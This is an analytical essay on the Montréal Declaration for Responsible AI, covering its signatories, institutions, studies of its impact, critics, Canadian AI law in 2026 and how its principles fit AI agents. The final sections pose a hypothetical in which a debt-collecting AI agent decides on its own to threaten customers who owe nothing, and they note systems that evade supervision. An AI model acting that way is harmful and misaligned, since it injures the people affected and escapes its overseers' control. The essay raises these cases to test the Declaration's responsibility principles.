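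The site puts fifteen names at the top, including the Ville de Montréal, Quebec's financial regulator, a large hospital, McGill University and Mila. Only one of them, the medical AI firm Imagia, is a company, and none makes the big general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. A stretch of 23 entries in the older Montréal Declaration list is more mixed and includes the Quebec Liberal Party, the construction company Pomerleau and the professional order of land surveyors. Nine of the 23 are from outside Canada. Two of them, "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", are probably the same firm, so the total may be slightly too high.

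### Institutions and money

Quebec's observatory on the social effects of AI, Obvia, dates from the same month as the Declaration. In early December 2018, a consortium led by Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval, won the mandate to set it up. The observatory started with about 160 researchers, just over half of them social scientists, and more than C$2 million a year for at least five years (Senneville-Robert, *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*, master's thesis, 2021). It was still publishing with money from the Fonds de recherche du Québec in April 2026, when it released *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

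Langlois worked on both the Declaration and the observatory. But the finished Declaration can't have led to the observatory's creation, because a strategy commissioned by the province's economy ministry had already recommended such a body in May 2018. The public consultation on the Declaration was well under way by then and may have contributed to the idea, as Senneville-Robert believes.

The project has also paid for much smaller things under its own name. One grant of $13,276 went to research on access to AI for people with disabilities, according to the Montréal Declaration news page. The page also announces translations and a summer school on AI and human rights, which about 40 people from 20 countries attended in June 2023. A report on the first four years covers initiatives "carried out on the basis of or inspired by" the principles, according to the Montréal Declaration (2022) notice.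 That definition is broad, since it can include work that people would have done without the Declaration.

The Declaration's consultation method may have had more influence abroad than its principles. In 2020 Dilhac led an international citizen deliberation on UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics, according to Obvia's *Faire le point sur l'intégration responsable de l'IA au Québec* (2026). His Montreal experience probably helped him get that role, but the role doesn't show that UNESCO took anything from the ten principles.

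### What the signatories did

The main study of the Declaration's effect on behaviour is small. Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics at Grenoble, spent three months in autumn 2023 studying its impact on people and organisations working with AI, especially in Quebec. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations, interviewed about ten, and read company websites and other documents. He asked why they had signed, how they applied the idea of responsibility and what they thought of the other principles. The project posted his report, *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023), online in 2024.

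Bretel found that some people signed the Declaration after bad experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Bretel also found that many signatories had little to do with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics.

A few interviewees described actual practices. At one organisation, the engineers delegate responsibility to an ethicist who follows the project from design to market. A social-economy organisation makes decisions by one vote per person, however much capital each holds. Neither practice is strong evidence that the Declaration had an effect. Social-economy organisations usually work that way anyway, and an engineer who leaves responsibility to the ethicist may feel less responsible. Many of the other answers are about what ought to happen, and four of Bretel's eleven interview summaries begin with "il faut" ("one must").

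Bretel concluded that the organisations were still working out which ethical and legal problems they faced. Responsibility got more attention than any other principle, as expected in a study about responsibility, and people often used the word to mean ethics.

Only about one in fifteen of the organisations he contacted gave an interview, and they were probably the keener ones. He didn't compare signatories with similar organisations that hadn't signed, or with their own behaviour before signing, so we can't tell whether a company would have hired an ethicist anyway. Dilhac was also one of the study's three supervisors, and the Université de Montréal helped to pay for it. The study is useful for learning how some signatories think, but it doesn't measure the Declaration's impact. A better test would match firms that signed with firms that didn't, then check whether, for example, the signatories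 became more willing to let outsiders audit their models.

### The coalition behind the consultation

Senneville-Robert wrote the thesis at INRS, a Quebec research university, and based it on twelve interviews with people in the Montreal and Toronto AI sectors and on newspapers and specialist publications. Only part of it concerns the Declaration, and another part covers Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that ran a large public consultation on redeveloping part of Toronto's waterfront.

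In this account, the Forum came at a very good time for AI in Montreal. IVADO, a local AI research institute, had won a C$93.6 million grant in September 2016, the federal government had announced an AI strategy in March 2017, and Google, Microsoft, Facebook and DeepMind were opening labs in the city. A group mostly from the Université de Montréal then brought in citizens through the workshops, and the provincial government came to support the same vision of responsible AI.

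Senneville-Robert argues that the workshops turned the views of about 500 people into democratic legitimacy that the organisers could use elsewhere. This legitimacy could help AI researchers in debates about society, where they had no special expertise, and in negotiations over new research institutions. Senneville-Robert calls the Declaration an "arme de légitimation massive" (a weapon of mass legitimation), but doesn't accuse the organisers of bad faith. The most cautious hypothesis in the thesis is that they sincerely cared about ethics and that their work also made Montreal more competitive.

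The main first-hand criticism of the workshops comes from an AI professor who attended one and has no connection to Mila or the private laboratories. The professor complained that participants discussed problems fifty years away instead of current ones, such as companies that trade in personal data. Organisers also asked questions with only one likely answer, such as whether it is good for robots to kill people. The professor called the result "demagogic validation" of something already in place.

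The point about leading questions is good. The complaint about the distant future is weaker, because the scenarios were set in 2025, only seven years ahead, and the final text deals with control over personal data. The environmental principle came from the workshops, which suggests that participants did more than approve what was already there.

Still, Senneville-Robert's argument could hold even if the workshops were good, because organisers can gain authority from an excellent consultation too. But supporting it requires several clear cases in which they used that authority to get something, and the thesis offers more theory than cases.

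### Enforcement, reputation and ties to industry

Joëlle Gélinas, a researcher at IRIS, a Quebec institute that studies social and economic questions, objected in 2019 that the Declaration contained grand principles but no specific constraints. Senneville-Robert quotes her as saying that it didn't concern economic activity at all. That goes too far, because the equity principle covers working conditions throughout the life of an AI system and treats people's online activity as labour that creates value. But she was right about constraints, since the Declaration sets no penalty for a company that signs it and then ignores its principles.

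One reply is that enforcement was always a job for governments. The text is addressed partly to politicians, and the authors wrote that its principles could be interpreted in legal terms. The same AI professor knew of companies that refused to sign on the advice of their lawyers, who didn't think a company could legally commit to it. The lawyers may have found the wording too vague, or feared that someone would hold the company to it. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that at least some firms didn't see signing as an empty gesture.

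Senneville-Robert also draws on Thilo Hagendorff, who criticizes AI ethics guidelines in general. Signatories have to turn abstract words such as "well-being" into instructions that researchers can follow. Bretel's interviews suggest that many hadn't yet done so.

Gélinas and two IRIS colleagues, Lomazzi and Lavoie-Moore, had a different complaint. They thought Montreal's reputation as the city of ethical AI gave local companies an ethical "seal" that helped them compete, without ensuring that the public, which had helped fund the industry, would share the benefits. The claim about competitiveness is hard to dispute, since Quebec's own 2018 strategy recommended expertise in responsible AI partly because it could make the region more competitive.

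Such a seal might also delay legislation. One of Bretel's interviewees said that ethics moves faster than law, and that organisations leave new technologies to ethicists for longer and longer because this is cheaper and more flexible. A lawyer was angry about this and thought that regulating AI was a job for lawyers. But nobody has shown that the Declaration delayed any particular law. Every workshop table wanted new legal provisions, and the final text urges politicians to set up a framework quickly.

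The Declaration's ties to industry are documented. Joëlle Pineau was running Facebook's Montreal AI laboratory when she sat on the committee that wrote the preliminary version, and Facebook had an interest in what the principles would say about personal data and advertising. But if Facebook hoped to soften the principles through her, it had little success. The final text opposes creating profiles to influence people without their consent, capturing their attention to make them dependent, and letting monopolies form.

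Industry influence would be harder to spot in what the organisers left out. For example, their June report included "more coercive" measures against companies' influence, which were gone by the December report. No evidence connects that change to Pineau or anyone else from industry. The university's interest may matter more than her seat, because Montreal's reputation for ethical AI helped it attract money and researchers.

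### AI law in late 2026

Canada has no general AI law, as the law firm Osler explains in *Trouver le juste équilibre*. The federal government proposed one in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, but the bill lapsed in 2025. On 15 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the core of the private-sector privacy law and create a new regulator, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). The new bill has no equivalent of the earlier AI rules, but it would require organisations to explain automated decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, as WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* points out.

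A national AI strategy released the same month signalled targeted legislation on AI risks. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that opposition politicians and independent experts found it "very short on details". Nichols's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026) reports that in September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still promising a powerful technology regulator.

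Quebec also had no AI-specific law in March 2024, according to Obvia (2024). The province's innovation council had just recommended one after consulting nearly 250 experts and holding a public forum for almost 1,500 people (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, *Prêt pour l'IA*, 2024). Whether Quebec has since acted on that advice is unconfirmed.

No known law or official policy cites the Declaration, though some resemble it. For example, the duty to explain decisions in Bill C-36 is close to the Declaration's principle of democratic participation. But the bill's phrase about legal or similarly significant effects is almost the same as one in the European Union's data protection regulation, adopted in 2016, so the Canadian drafters had an older and closer model than the Declaration.

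The Paris Call on AI safety, which Canada joined on 9 November 2026, uses similar wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the "responsible development" of AI, but the phrase is too common to show where it came from.

Shared people are slightly better evidence of influence. In August 2026, four major Quebec parties endorsed a code of conduct on using AI in politics, which IVADO (2026) had produced with another centre, CEIMIA. IVADO has signed the Declaration, and Guillaume Chicoisne, who helped write the preliminary version, was affiliated with IVADO. These links make it plausible that the Declaration influenced the code, but establishing that would take a citation or a statement from the people who wrote the code.

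### The Declaration and the AI of 2026

The Declaration was presented as an "open guidance document" and was expected to need changes. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include today's agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Bretel concluded in 2023 that the concepts didn't need updating, even for generative AI, though the recommendations might. That seems right about the broad concepts, but some clauses on caution and responsibility fit agents badly.

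The caution principle requires strict tests before a system goes on the market. If a developer uses a powerful model internally before putting it on the market, only the general duty to foresee and prevent harm would apply during that time. The clause on restricting access to an algorithm applies only when misuse is highly probable, so it doesn't cover a small chance that someone will use a freely available model to make a biological weapon.

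Another problem is that the responsibility principle requires a human decision only if there is time. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect overdue payments, and the agent decides by itself to threaten customers who owe nothing. An agent that sends a thousand messages an hour leaves no time for a human decision, even though the company chose that speed. If the threats are a crime, the principle still holds anyone who negligently allowed them responsible.

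So far the principle works fairly well, but under its last clause it isn't reasonable to blame developers or users when a system has proved reliable and people used it as intended. The company could reply that the agent had worked well for months and that collecting debts was its intended use. If that defence succeeds, nobody is to blame, since the agent can't be responsible either. The clause is also hard to apply to a general-purpose system, which has no single intended use and may be reliable at some tasks but not others.

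Neither principle specifies how to respond to a system that evades supervision, and neither requires the shut-off mechanisms that Quebec's order of engineers had asked for. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the Forum's scientific committee, went much further in October 2026 by urging safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies.
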